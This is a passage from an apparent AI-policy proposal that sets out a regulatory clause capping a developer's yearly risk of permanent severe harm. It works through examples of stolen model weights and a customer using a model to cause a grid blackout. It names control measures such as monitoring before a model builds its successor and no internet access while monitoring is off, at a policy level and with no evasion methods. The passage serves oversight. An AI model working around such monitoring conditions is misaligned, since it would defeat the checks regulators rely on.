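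5. *Prohibited steps.* Whatever its estimates, the company may not publish the weights of a model if its safety case depends on safeguards that a recipient could remove. It may not use a new model to develop a successor until the assessor has accepted evidence that staff can monitor the new model. It may not give a model access to the internet or to company systems while monitoring is off.
6. *Assessor.* The regulator appoints the assessor, who may add scenarios and publish without the company's approval. Evidence that the company withholds from the assessor does not count. If the company redacts evidence from the published report, the assessor must say whether the conclusion depends on it.
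7. *Review.* Each classification expires after 12 months, or when the company begins using a more capable model, if that is sooner. The harm then counts as permanent again. The regulator must review the whole clause by 31 December 2027.

A ratio of 2 is at the upper end of what most of the economic arguments support. It also keeps the burden of proof manageable, because a company whose total risk of severe harm is below 1 in 20,000 passes even if every disaster counts as permanent. Only companies using more than half of their allowance have to prove that some harms are recoverable. At a ratio of 100, any company using more than 1% of its allowance would have to prove this.

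The ten-year recovery period is a compromise. Developers would want a longer one, because it would make more harms recoverable. Ten years is enough to rebuild most infrastructure, and people can reasonably forecast that far ahead. The drawback is that some harms from which a society would eventually recover, such as a 40-year dictatorship, count as permanent. The low ratio limits this drawback. If a company's only risk were of such a harm, counting it as permanent would halve the yearly probability that the clause allows. At a ratio of 100, it would cut that probability to a hundredth.

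### Theft of model weights

Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that thieves will steal its best model's weights, and a 1 in 50 chance that they would then cause severe harm. The combined risk is 2 in 100,000 a year, and by default all of it counts as permanent under the clause.

The company will find it hard to show that harm from a stolen model is recoverable. Its monitors and shutdown system don't work on a stolen copy, so evidence about them is irrelevant. It could still argue that society would repair the damage, but thieves who keep a working copy can attack again during the repairs. The clause therefore treats a series of attacks as one harm. Otherwise a company could class ten blackouts as ten separate recoverable events, even if the region never had time to recover between them. The company's best argument would be that the stolen model becomes harmless as defenders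 improve. That is plausible if the model is used to exploit software vulnerabilities, which people can fix, but much less plausible if it provides instructions for making a pathogen.

The list of prohibited steps also has a gap in this case. The clause stops the company from publishing the weights, but thieves could take them if its security is poor, with the same result. The only restraint on poor security is the estimate of 1 in 1,000, which the company makes itself. A rule-maker should probably add a ban on training or storing any model above a certain level of ability without meeting a minimum security standard. An inspector could check compliance without relying on anybody's estimate of the risk of theft.

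### A cyberattack on a power grid

Suppose the same company also estimates a 4 in 100,000 chance that a customer will use its model to cause a severe blackout. Adding the risk from theft brings the total to 6 in 100,000, which meets the overall limit. But all of that risk counts as permanent by default, and the limit for permanent harm is 5 in 100,000, so the company fails unless it can show that some of the harm would be recoverable.

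The company should be able to pass. Theft already accounts for 2 of the 5 in 100,000 allowed for permanent risk, which leaves 3 for the grid, so the company has to show only that at least a quarter of severe blackouts would be recoverable. If the public body responsible for the grid put the probability of not recovering at 10%, the total permanent risk would be 2.4 in 100,000, well under the limit.

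At a ratio of 10, the limit for permanent harm would be 1 in 100,000. The risk from theft alone would exceed that limit, so the company would fail however good its evidence about the grid was. If it cut the risk of theft to a quarter of its current level, it would still need to show that no more than 12.5% of severe blackouts would be permanent.

The strongest evidence would come from the grid's operators, who could show that they can restart the grid after a total shutdown, run it by hand and replace damaged equipment from stock. The claim would fail if an attack could destroy more large transformers than the country has spares for, since new ones can take years to arrive, or if the attackers could reach the backups too. A region might also get its electricity back within months but lose its elected government during the emergency. Under the clause, the assessor would have to judge recovery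 by when the government returned, because that took longer.

If the public body has put the probability of non-recovery at 10%, and a region then recovers from a real attack much less well than the body forecast, the body should raise the figure for every developer without waiting for the review date.
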